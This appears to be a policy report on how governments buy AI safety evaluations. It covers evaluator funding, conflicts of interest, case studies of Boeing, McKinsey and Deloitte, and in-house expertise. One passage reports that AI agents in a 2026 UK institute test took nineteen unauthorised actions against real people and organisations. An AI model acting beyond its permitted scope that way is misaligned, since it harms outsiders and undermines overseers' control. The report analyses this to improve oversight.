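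Under the proposal, an oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and inspect their work. A fund administrator, with separate governance, would collect the fees, assign the evaluations and pay for them. Neither developers nor IVOs would have a role in running it. The system would work in several steps:

1. Each company pays a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the number and complexity of its models and how often they change.
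2. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan of what they would test, how, and what access they would need.
3. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules checks the bids for technical quality, security and staffing, then compares the prices of those that pass. It can also rotate work between IVOs.
4. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
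5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages, such as collecting data and delivering a final report. Payment does not depend on whether the model passes, and an IVO does not earn more for finding more faults.

The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward an evaluator for a convenient result. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. If a company withheld information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence for a conclusion. An IVO also could not sell advice to a company it evaluates, which would rule out an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic.

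The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. This is one of the proposal's most useful features, because a second test by another team is a direct way to check whether the first evaluator was too lenient. Other money would go to new testing methods, new IVOs, public reporting and administration.

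Kalkar and colleagues draw on five existing bodies:

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the people doing the checking |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | Companies choose their auditors; the board inspects the auditors |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's "skilled person" reviews | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm |
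| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | The board and its trustees have a role separate from Meta's management |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Member brands, on a sliding scale | The Accord's own organisation runs the programmes |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Committees independent of the sponsors |

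The accounting board is a limited precedent because its compulsory fees pay for the supervision of auditors, while companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. It shows that a government can collect money from an industry to fund oversight, but not that a central body can assign the work well. The British regulator comes closest to the proposal because it can appoint a reviewer and bill the firm. However, it does this only for selected firms, and an AI fund might have to assign evaluations routinely. The other three depend on voluntary contributions, which a company could stop paying after a bad report.

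A common fund would also make IVOs dependent on its administrator. If nearly all evaluation work came through one administrator, an IVO that fell out with it could go out of business. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, a public body to approve the budget and a yearly independent audit of the accounts. These would make favouritism easier to detect, but the people assigning evaluations would still need enough technical knowledge to tell a good plan from one that is merely cheap.

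Most of the necessary institutions do not exist. Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, so developers there will probably hire auditors directly unless lawmakers create a fund before then. A state could start by letting a public agency pick the auditor from a list and bill the developer, as the British regulator can. That would remove the developer's choice of auditor without requiring a permanent fund.

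## Earlier cases: Boeing's certification, McKinsey at the FDA and Deloitte in Australia

Licensed AI evaluators would be new, but governments have relied on private firms for safety work in other fields for decades. Some of these arrangements went wrong, and official inquiries or released correspondence have documented how in detail. The regulator overseeing Boeing lost the expertise it needed to supervise the company. McKinsey did not disclose a conflict of interest between its clients, and an Australian department failed to check a report it had bought from Deloitte.

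### Boeing and the flight-control software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work to private individuals and companies. The agency has never had enough engineers to examine every detail of every design, and the manufacturer's own engineers usually know the aircraft best.

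For many years the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing to check designs on its behalf, and they answered to FAA staff. In 2009 Boeing joined a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA authorised a unit inside the company instead. Boeing chose and managed the unit's members, who acted for the FAA while being paid by Boeing. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen staff.

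Boeing wrote plans showing how it would prove that each part of an aircraft met the rules. The FAA decided which plans to review itself and which to leave to the Boeing unit. For the 737 MAX, the FAA kept most of them at first, but by late 2016 it had handed most over.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed situations, but in 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

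A false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew Boeing had made the MCAS software more powerful, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, though they needed the information for their decisions. The training officials had agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

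Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a 2012 test in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

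### What the congressional inquiry found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, who received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

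Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. But the committee argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in less than five months, the rules needed fixing.

Lack of expertise was a problem at Boeing too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A regulator that relies on a company's knowledge may therefore find that the company, or at least the person who signs the approval, lacks it.

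In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Such pressure might have made employees hesitate to report a fault even when they understood it.

Expertise alone would not have prevented the second crash. After the first, FAA specialists estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. FAA managers accepted that risk, warning pilots but letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Loss of expertise helps explain how MCAS passed certification, but capture better explains why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

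### How the law on certification changed

The committee wanted the FAA to develop "a more aggressive certification and oversight structure", according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it in several ways:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and it assigns its own safety advisers to them.
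- Manufacturers must not interfere with the members' work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features.
- Congress authorised money for the FAA to hire engineers, software specialists and experts on human behaviour.

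These rules address several failures in the MAX's certification. The disclosure rule, for example, would have required Boeing to tell the FAA how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. But the FAA would still have needed someone who understood why the number mattered, so the money for specialists may be as important as the new duties.

The Act also created a panel of experts to review safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and made it harder to retaliate against members, but that managers could still affect the pay and furlough ranking of these employees, who had to judge their own employer's work.

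In 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, which it had delegated to Boeing. It let Boeing resume part of this work in September 2025. A regulator can take back delegated work only if it has staff who can do it.

### How far the Boeing case applies to AI

The FAA's training officials based their decision on an early version of MCAS. An AI testing body can also lose track of a changing system, because developers often change a model or its safeguards after outside testers have seen it. A contractor's report on the earlier version may then mislead the officials who read it. The risk is greater if one team manages the contract, another talks to the developer and a third advises ministers.

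The AI Office is also outnumbered, as its small evaluation unit has to supervise six sets of contractors as well as the developers. The FAA lost expertise, but the UK institute has gained it as it has grown.

The comparison fails most obviously because Boeing certified its own product, while a hired evaluator tests another company's. Faculty might have upset a business partner by finding a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model, but it would not have had to redesign a product or delay sales of its own. Boeing's certification work is more like the safety tests that developers run on their own models. An evaluator that works inside a developer and is paid by it falls somewhere between the two.

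The FAA also had advantages that AI testers lack. It could refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas the UK institute and CAISI cannot stop a release. It had detailed engineering standards and decades of accident records, while AI evaluators still disagree about whether their tests measure the right things. A weak supervisor could do less harm in AI because fewer decisions depend on its approval, but it would find it harder to recognize poor work by a contractor.

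### McKinsey's work for the FDA and Purdue

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and monitors their safety, paid the consulting firm McKinsey more than $140 million from 2008 to early 2022. From 2004 to 2019, McKinsey also worked on at least 75 projects for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Some were about sales and others were about how to deal with the FDA.

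The main account of this overlap is *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. The report found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid manufacturers on related topics, in some cases at the same time. The table gives its main examples.

| Work for the FDA | Work for Purdue by the same consultants |
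|---|---|
| 2011: defining an office's role in monitoring drug safety | 2009: a project that advised Purdue to resist strict treatment under an FDA opioid safety programme, which the same office helped to oversee |
| 2011: a $1.8 million contract to improve drug safety | At the same time, for at least four consultants: projects to persuade the FDA that Purdue's opioids were safe, including scripts for a meeting about OxyContin for children |
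| 2014 to 2018: three projects on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring medicines already on sale | At the same time: advice from one senior consultant |
| 2017: a $2.7 million contract to modernise the Office of New Drugs | At the same time: advice from one partner on the market for a new opioid and another drug, which Purdue would soon submit to that office |

The number of affected contracts is uncertain. According to the committee's summary, 37 FDA contracts had at least one consultant who also worked, or had previously worked, for Purdue. But McKinsey also handed over staffing lists for 37 FDA projects, out of 76 contracts in government records. Either every project on the lists had an overlap, or the staff who wrote the summary confused the two figures. The other 39 contracts could also have had overlaps. The count of 22 consultants may be too low for the same reason, so the committee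 was right to describe it as a minimum.

McKinsey used its government work to attract private clients. In 2014 a partner told Purdue's chief executive that the firm offered an "unequaled capability based on who we know and what we know", and mentioned its work for the FDA. Less than a week later, McKinsey confirmed several projects with Purdue. In 2016 another partner encouraged colleagues to tell Purdue about their work on Sentinel. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform also found that consultants appeared to have shared FDA proposals within the firm after senior officials asked McKinsey to limit who saw them.

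The inquiry found signs that McKinsey's work for Purdue had influenced government, though it did not prove that the work had changed an FDA decision on a drug. In 2018 consultants who had worked for Purdue contributed to a memo for the incoming health secretary, Alex Azar, and one of them wanted it to emphasise the social benefits of opioids. McKinsey consultants also discussed how a colleague's claim about opioids had ended up in a speech by the FDA's commissioner, even though the colleague had "made it up entirely". The claim's inclusion in the speech was a failure of checking and possibly also a result of the conflict of interest.

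### What McKinsey disclosed

The FDA had to deal with conflicts of interest before awarding a contract, and it relied on its contractors to report them. One McKinsey contract, which covered ten of the projects, required the firm to state that it knew of no facts that would create an organisational conflict of interest, and to disclose any conflict that arose.

The FDA told senators that it was not aware of any such disclosure by McKinsey on those ten projects. McKinsey gave the committee no document showing that it had told the agency about its work for opioid makers. McKinsey had an internal policy on reporting conflicts, but in the same policy it told staff to limit disclosures to what was "absolutely necessary".

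McKinsey pointed out that its proposals to the FDA often mentioned its experience in the pharmaceutical industry, but the committee considered these mentions too vague. In 2019, for example, a senior consultant's biography described work on a technology to deter opioid abuse, but did not name Purdue or say that he had advised it while working for the FDA. An official who read it could have taken his industry experience as a qualification without learning that he had a conflict of interest.

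McKinsey said in its *Statement on Report by the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022) that its work for the FDA concerned administration and operations, such as organisational structures and technology, and that it had never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or particular medicines. According to NCMA's *McKinsey & Company’s Alleged Conflicts of Interest*, the firm also accepted that its work for opioid manufacturers, "while lawful, fell short" of its own standards. Consulting.us's *McKinsey grilled by house committee over parallel work in opioid case* reports that the firm's head, Bob Sternfels, told the committee that new policies would prevent a repeat.

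The distinction between operations and decisions is reasonable, and it makes the case less serious than if McKinsey had reviewed OxyContin for the FDA. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a consultant who helps decide what a drug safety office should monitor can affect every drug the office deals with, including a private client's.

The FDA could have done more to check for conflicts of interest itself. It said it learned of McKinsey's opioid clients from the media in early 2021, but newspapers had reported the firm's work for Purdue two years earlier, when a Massachusetts lawsuit revealed it. A search of recent news would have given the agency reason to ask about a conflict, even without disclosure from McKinsey.

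### What followed for McKinsey and the conflict rules

The month after the committee's report, MM+M reported that the FDA was cutting ties with McKinsey. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle criminal and civil investigations into its work for Purdue. The civil settlement covered allegations that McKinsey had failed to disclose its conflict of interest to the FDA. Martin Elling, a former senior partner, later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records.

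Reform of the general rules has been slower. The sponsors of the 2022 law on organisational conflicts of interest cited McKinsey's work for both the FDA and opioid makers. Congress gave the government 18 months to issue new procurement rules, but the government did not publish its proposal until January 2025 and still has not adopted it.

### How far the McKinsey case applies to AI

Several suppliers of AI evaluations, including SecureBio and Faculty, have worked for both governments and developers. They could pass on to developers what they know about a government's methods, as McKinsey's consultants were in a position to do for Purdue.

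The McKinsey case also shows why it matters which individuals do the work. Even when a firm truthfully says that it serves both sides through separate teams, a buyer cannot verify this without staffing lists. Even the committee, which had powers that an ordinary buyer lacks, received lists for fewer than half of the FDA contracts. DSIT has not published comparable information about Faculty's staff.

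McKinsey kept its client list secret, whereas Faculty, SecureBio and Accenture have announced or openly discussed their work for AI developers, so their government clients almost certainly knew about it. In AI, it is usually unclear what the buyer did about a conflict it knew of, so a stricter duty to disclose would achieve less than it might have at the FDA.

McKinsey advised the FDA on how to organise its work, so any benefit to Purdue would have been indirect. An AI evaluator who reports that a particular model is safe can benefit its developer immediately. If the developer is also a client, the conflict is more direct than McKinsey's, even if the sums are much smaller.

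### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

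Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The firm could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully, according to ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025). ACOSS, a welfare organisation, wanted the government to abolish the system.

The report also cited books and articles that do not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of examples. One was a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had not written it.

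Five days later the journalist found a more serious error. Deloitte had quoted a judge in a well-known Federal Court case about unlawful welfare debts, but the quotation did not appear in the court's orders. The paragraphs Deloitte cited did not exist, and it had misspelled the judge's name. The invented quotation mattered because Deloitte was reviewing whether a welfare system was lawful.

### What the department checked

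Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the references before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, which the department later released. Nine were broken links in the footnotes, three of which led to a "page not found" error, and the others concerned page numbers. The official described all 12 as formatting issues and planned for the department to send any remaining comments by the end of the next day.

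Several of the broken links were simple typing mistakes, but nobody seems to have asked whether the missing sources existed. A later line-by-line check, included in the same documents, marked many references as accurate and others as impossible to find. One of the missing sources was a 2018 overview of the framework, attributed to a predecessor of the department. The government did not create that predecessor until 2020, and the department was better placed than any outside academic to notice the mistake.

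After an internal assessment, the department had let Deloitte use a tool based on ChatGPT for a different task, analysing the system's code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that its team had also used AI to format citations and shorten a summary of the court case. In the same letter, which the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The errors the department knows about came from this apparently trivial work, which it had not approved, rather than from the difficult technical work for which it had assessed the tool.

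### Deloitte's explanations and the refund

Deloitte's first explanation was misleading. In a draft media statement, it said that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. The same day, it assured the department that the errors affected only footnotes and the reference list. The invented quotation, which was in the main text, proved this wrong within a week.

Some of the corrections also raised doubts, because the original passages seem unlikely to have relied on the replacement sources. Deloitte had cited Crawford's non-existent book in six footnotes, each with different page numbers. It replaced all six citations with the same chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. It also replaced an invented article about social security with a real one by the same author about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office.

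On 8 September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11, or about 22 per cent of the contract. That payment had depended on a final report that met professional standards, so the department had a clear basis for its claim. Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that it had explained the cause of the errors. The employment department objected, saying Deloitte had apologised for the errors but never told it that AI had caused them.

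Deloitte repaid the money and sent a corrected report on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer. It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Joanne Gorton, chief executive of the Australian firm, accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The corrected report also had to be corrected, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a new version replaced it on 3 February 2026.

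Deloitte's findings may be right, because its analysis of the code did not depend on academic articles. But the reference check did not test that analysis. If the department had no staff who could repeat some of the code review, it had to rely on Deloitte's word for the most important part of the report.

### What changed in Australian procurement

The Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). It then asked other agencies that had hired Deloitte in the previous year whether they had concerns about its work. By December it was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The outcome of that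 review is unclear. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story reposted by amediadragon.

The government also planned contract clauses that would require suppliers to be open about their use of generative AI and make them fully responsible for their work whether or not they used it, Oberon Review reports. These clauses would make it easier to recover money after a mistake, but they would not make departments read reports more carefully.

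New procurement rules that took effect on 17 November 2025 require officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, does not link the rules to Deloitte. It mentions that the government's reports on large consultancy contracts had recorded no breaches of the supplier code of conduct. Those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, so they would have left out Deloitte's review whatever the investigation concluded.

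### How far the Deloitte case applies to AI evaluation

Deloitte also supplies the UK institute and CAISI, but its national firms are separate legal entities, so the Australian errors are weak evidence about the quality of its AI evaluations. It is more useful to compare the buyers.

An evaluation report can contain the same kind of error. A supplier might use a language model to write test questions, grade answers or summarise transcripts, and its staff might miss some of the model's mistakes. A buyer who checks only the report's layout and conclusions would miss them too. The UK institute has researchers who could check the underlying work, but a buyer without such staff would be in much the same position as the Australian department.

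Some errors would be easier to catch in AI testing than in a review like Deloitte's. A buyer with the code and access to the model can repeat a test and compare the scores, whereas repeating Deloitte's review would have required new interviews and a second examination of a large government system.

Outsiders, however, would be much less likely to find such mistakes in an AI evaluation. Rudge could find the false references because the department had published the report and anyone could look up the works it cited. Governments keep many AI evaluations secret, often for good security reasons, and few academics have access to the unreleased models. If a supplier made a similar mistake in a confidential test of a model's biological abilities, the buyer's own staff might be the only people able to find it.

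## Which evaluation tasks a government has to be able to do itself

A government can hire a virologist to write test questions, but it still needs someone who can tell whether they are the right questions. How much expertise it has to keep in-house depends on the task. The table lists who did each task in the British, EU and American cases, as far as public records show.

| Task | UK | EU | US | What could go wrong if government could not do it |
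|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to test | The institute's staff; Faculty mapped ways of attacking closed systems | The AI Act and its code set the main categories; contractors help the AI Office define scenarios | CAISI, other agencies and the White House | Nobody tests for a danger that a contractor overlooked |
| Designing tests | Staff and suppliers such as Deloitte and Rethink Priorities | Contractors, including FAR.AI and SecureBio | CAISI and its suppliers | The test measures something other than the real danger |
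| Holding secret test sets | The institute, though suppliers know the tests they wrote | The Commission, though contractors know the tests they wrote | CAISI and its parent agency, NIST | A developer learns the questions and trains its model on them |
| Running models | Mostly the institute's staff | Contractors do complex work when the AI Office asks | CAISI's staff | Officials cannot repeat a result or stop a test that has gone wrong |
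| Recruiting specialists | The institute, with exceptions to normal hiring rules; suppliers provide rarer skills | The Commission, with rules on nationality and languages; contractors provide most subject experts | CAISI, national laboratories and suppliers | The few experts all work for firms that the government cannot check |
| Scoring | Staff and automated graders; DSIT sought a supplier to help check the graders | Contractors write the procedures and measure how well human experts do | Probably CAISI and its suppliers | One lenient grader distorts every result |
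| Interpreting results | The institute's staff | The AI Office, using thresholds that contractors help to set | CAISI's staff | Officials mistake a weak test for a safe model |
| Deciding what follows | Usually the developer, because the institute cannot stop a release | The Commission | The Commerce Department and the White House | A contractor's or developer's threshold becomes government policy |

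The UK, the US and the EU all buy help with designing tests, and none lets a contractor make the final decision. The biggest difference is that British and American officials run models themselves much more than EU officials do.

The UK institute's 2026 incident, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations, showed why it helps to have engineers on staff. The agents took nineteen unauthorised actions across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. A government without engineers could have ordered a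 contractor to stop, but it would have had to trust the contractor's judgement about when it was safe to start again.

American agencies have tried different ways of combining public and private work on test questions. In October 2026 Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other agencies can use a published benchmark, but developers can train models on any of its public questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST plans to grade models on data that it alone provides. This would give NIST more control over who sees the questions.

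### A method for dividing work between public and private bodies

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, proposed a method for deciding who should audit advanced AI. They use "audit" broadly enough to include safety evaluations, and they divide each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. The method has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the work is. It is critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are uncertain, if developers' claims are expensive to verify or if the test produces sensitive information.
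2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine tests favours private firms.
3. Choose a suitable auditor. The options are a public body, an outsider appointed by government, a firm selected by the developer, and the developer's own staff. Critical work should go to a public body or its appointee.

The method draws on nine existing systems of oversight, eight in the United States and one in the EU. Stein and colleagues rated each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, including those in the first step. They also estimated how many people the public bodies employed for this work. They then estimated how many people those bodies would need if each industry were the size of the American advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion.

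| Subject of oversight | Average rating | Public staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Cyber security of defence contractors | 1.86 | No estimate | No estimate |
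| Cyber security of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.70–2.86 | | |

Public bodies generally did more of the work where the ratings were high. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved throughout.

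Stein and colleagues want officials to take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information or require access to a model's internals. They would leave standard benchmark tests and audits of a company's management and security mostly to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of public staff if AI remains high-risk and a few companies continue to dominate it.

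The weakest part of the argument is the rating for AI. A rating of 1.70 would place AI below power grids, where the public body is small, and a rating of 2.86 would place it above nuclear plants. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that their staffing figures are very rough. Scaling by industry size turns a count of 40 nuclear specialists into an estimate of as many as 2,000, but a developer's revenue is weak evidence of how many tests its models need. The study also describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure whether that division works. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated most of its review of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

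### A biological test of an unreleased model

A government may want to know whether an unreleased model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. This work is critical because a failure could harm people far beyond the model's users. Experts disagree about how well test scores predict what a beginner could do in a laboratory, and verification is expensive because it may require an uplift study. The results are also sensitive, since a transcript of a successful answer might help an attacker.

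Efficiency matters less here because there are few models to test, but it still affects staffing. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen people. CAISI has agreements with five developers. If each released six models a year, and testing each model for biological threats took a dozen people three weeks, that work alone would need about 24 full-time testers. That would be at least a third of CAISI's staff, so the center would probably need outside help.

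A mixed team would suit the method best. Officials would choose the threat, hold the questions and judge the results. Virologists appointed by the government could write questions and help run the test, with security clearance if they needed access to the model's internals. Stein and colleagues suggest that senior staff from the developer could join such a team, because they know the model best. They could explain how it works without seeing the secret questions.

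A firm chosen by the developer would be unsuitable because it might try to please the developer to win more work. A firm appointed by the government still has this problem if it has other clients, and Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest. SecureBio, for example, also works for Anthropic, so a government could let it write questions for one of Anthropic's models but have someone else score the answers.

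If the government only wanted to compare models' scores on published multiple-choice questions about biology, it could give this simpler test to a private firm. The risk of a leak would be small, and another firm could cheaply repeat the test. But a high score on such questions does not show that a beginner could carry out the laboratory work.

### What nuclear guidance says a buyer must keep

Nuclear safety has detailed guidance on what work an organisation should keep in-house when it uses contractors. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises national regulators, while Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets expectations for companies that run nuclear sites. An AI institute is more like a regulator than a site operator, but ONR's guidance is more specific about which jobs to keep.

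The IAEA accepts that a regulator may permanently outsource some specialised or infrequent work. But it wants the regulator to have adequate competence in every function, so that it can frame a request for advice, supervise the work and evaluate the result. The regulator should also have enough staff to operate without depending on outside experts being immediately available.

Under the IAEA's guidance, the regulator should approve and supervise a contractor's dealings with regulated companies, so that nobody mistakes the contractor's comments for official demands. In AI, the same rule would also make it harder for a contractor to discuss a secret test with a developer.

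A nuclear operator can have a contractor write its safety case, the argument and evidence that a plant is safe, but the operator must know enough to challenge the data, assumptions and method. It should also be able to lead the presentation of the case to the regulator, ONR. ONR does not expect the operator to be able to carry out every detailed analysis. An AI institute could apply the same standard by asking its own staff to explain to a minister, without the supplier present, why a model's score matters.

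Nuclear operators list the posts that affect safety in a document called the nuclear baseline, which also identifies who acts as the intelligent customer. They look for weak points, such as a job that only one person or one supplier can do, and plan for that person's absence or the end of the contract. The same exercise would be especially useful in AI, where an institute might have one virologist whom a developer could hire away.

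ONR considers direct employment the most secure arrangement, but it lets some "embedded contractors" count towards an operator's core capability. They must complete the operator's training and follow its procedures, as employees do. A biologist on a long placement at an AI institute might qualify, but a consultant who attended weekly meetings would not. The institute would still have to check whether the biologist's employer also worked for developers.

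### Posts and skills for an AI institute

Translated to AI, the nuclear guidance suggests a list like this:

| Post | What the person must be able to do | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| Threat lead for each risk area | Choose which dangers to test for and notice what a contractor's threat model leaves out | Virology, cyber security or another relevant subject; security clearance |
| Test designer for each risk area | Write the specification and judge whether a harmless stand-in tracks the real danger | Experimental design and knowledge of AI models |
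| Evaluation engineer | Rerun a supplier's test, change its settings, read the transcripts and stop an unsafe run | Software engineering, elicitation and computer security |
| Scoring lead | Compare automated grades with human ones and estimate the uncertainty in a result | Statistics |
| Test custodian | Control and record who sees secret questions | Information security |
| Technical contract manager | Set milestones, check for conflicts of interest and supervise suppliers' contact with developers | Procurement, with enough technical knowledge to question a supplier |

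The institute's director would be accountable for the final interpretation. ONR similarly treats an operator's board as the ultimate intelligent customer and considers it good practice to train board members for the role.

An institute that puts two people in each post, to cover absences and departures, would need four people for each risk area and eight for the shared posts. The EU's tender covers five risk areas, so the AI Office would need 28 people. Its evaluation unit had 36 in August 2026. On this rough count, the unit is large enough to be an intelligent customer if it has the right mix of skills, but that would leave only eight people for everything else. Doing most of the testing itself would require far more people.

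### Designing a test, running it and controlling the infrastructure

Governments can also share the work with one another, but taking part in a joint test does not necessarily teach a government to run its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish between three kinds of power:

- Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Setting the overall rules gives an evaluator more of this power than contributing tasks to someone else's framework.
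- Execution means running the models.
- Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that a test needs. An evaluator has it only if a provider cannot withdraw those resources at will.

They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The table covers six of the ten institutes. It shows how many joint tests each institute took part in, and in how many of those it had a particular role.

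| Institute | Led at least part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | None of 2 | None of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | None of 2 | 1 of 2 | None of 2 |
| Canada | None of 2 | None of 2 | None of 2 |

The institutes that led the tests also ran the models and built the main tools for analysing the results. Other countries could influence a test's content without controlling the test, as Kenya did. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the lead institute ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments, and there is no record that Kenya could rerun them.

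This division of work may have affected quality. Automated graders in the July test disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grading model, and did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the graders. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

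National wealth does not fully explain the division either, because Canada also did not run models. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise. Adan and colleagues relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work.

In the African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Two teams that controlled both design and infrastructure, Sunbird AI in Uganda and a group of South African universities, had a high degree of independence. This result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The infrastructure can be modest. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips.

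In the July test, the AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed, the reverse of Kenya's role. Its €9 million tender could likewise leave it with the right to use tests that its staff did not write and may not know how to change. The UK institute designs tests and has its own software, but it can lose access to new models, as it did in September 2026, so it does not fully control its infrastructure.

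### Whether a permanent staff can keep up

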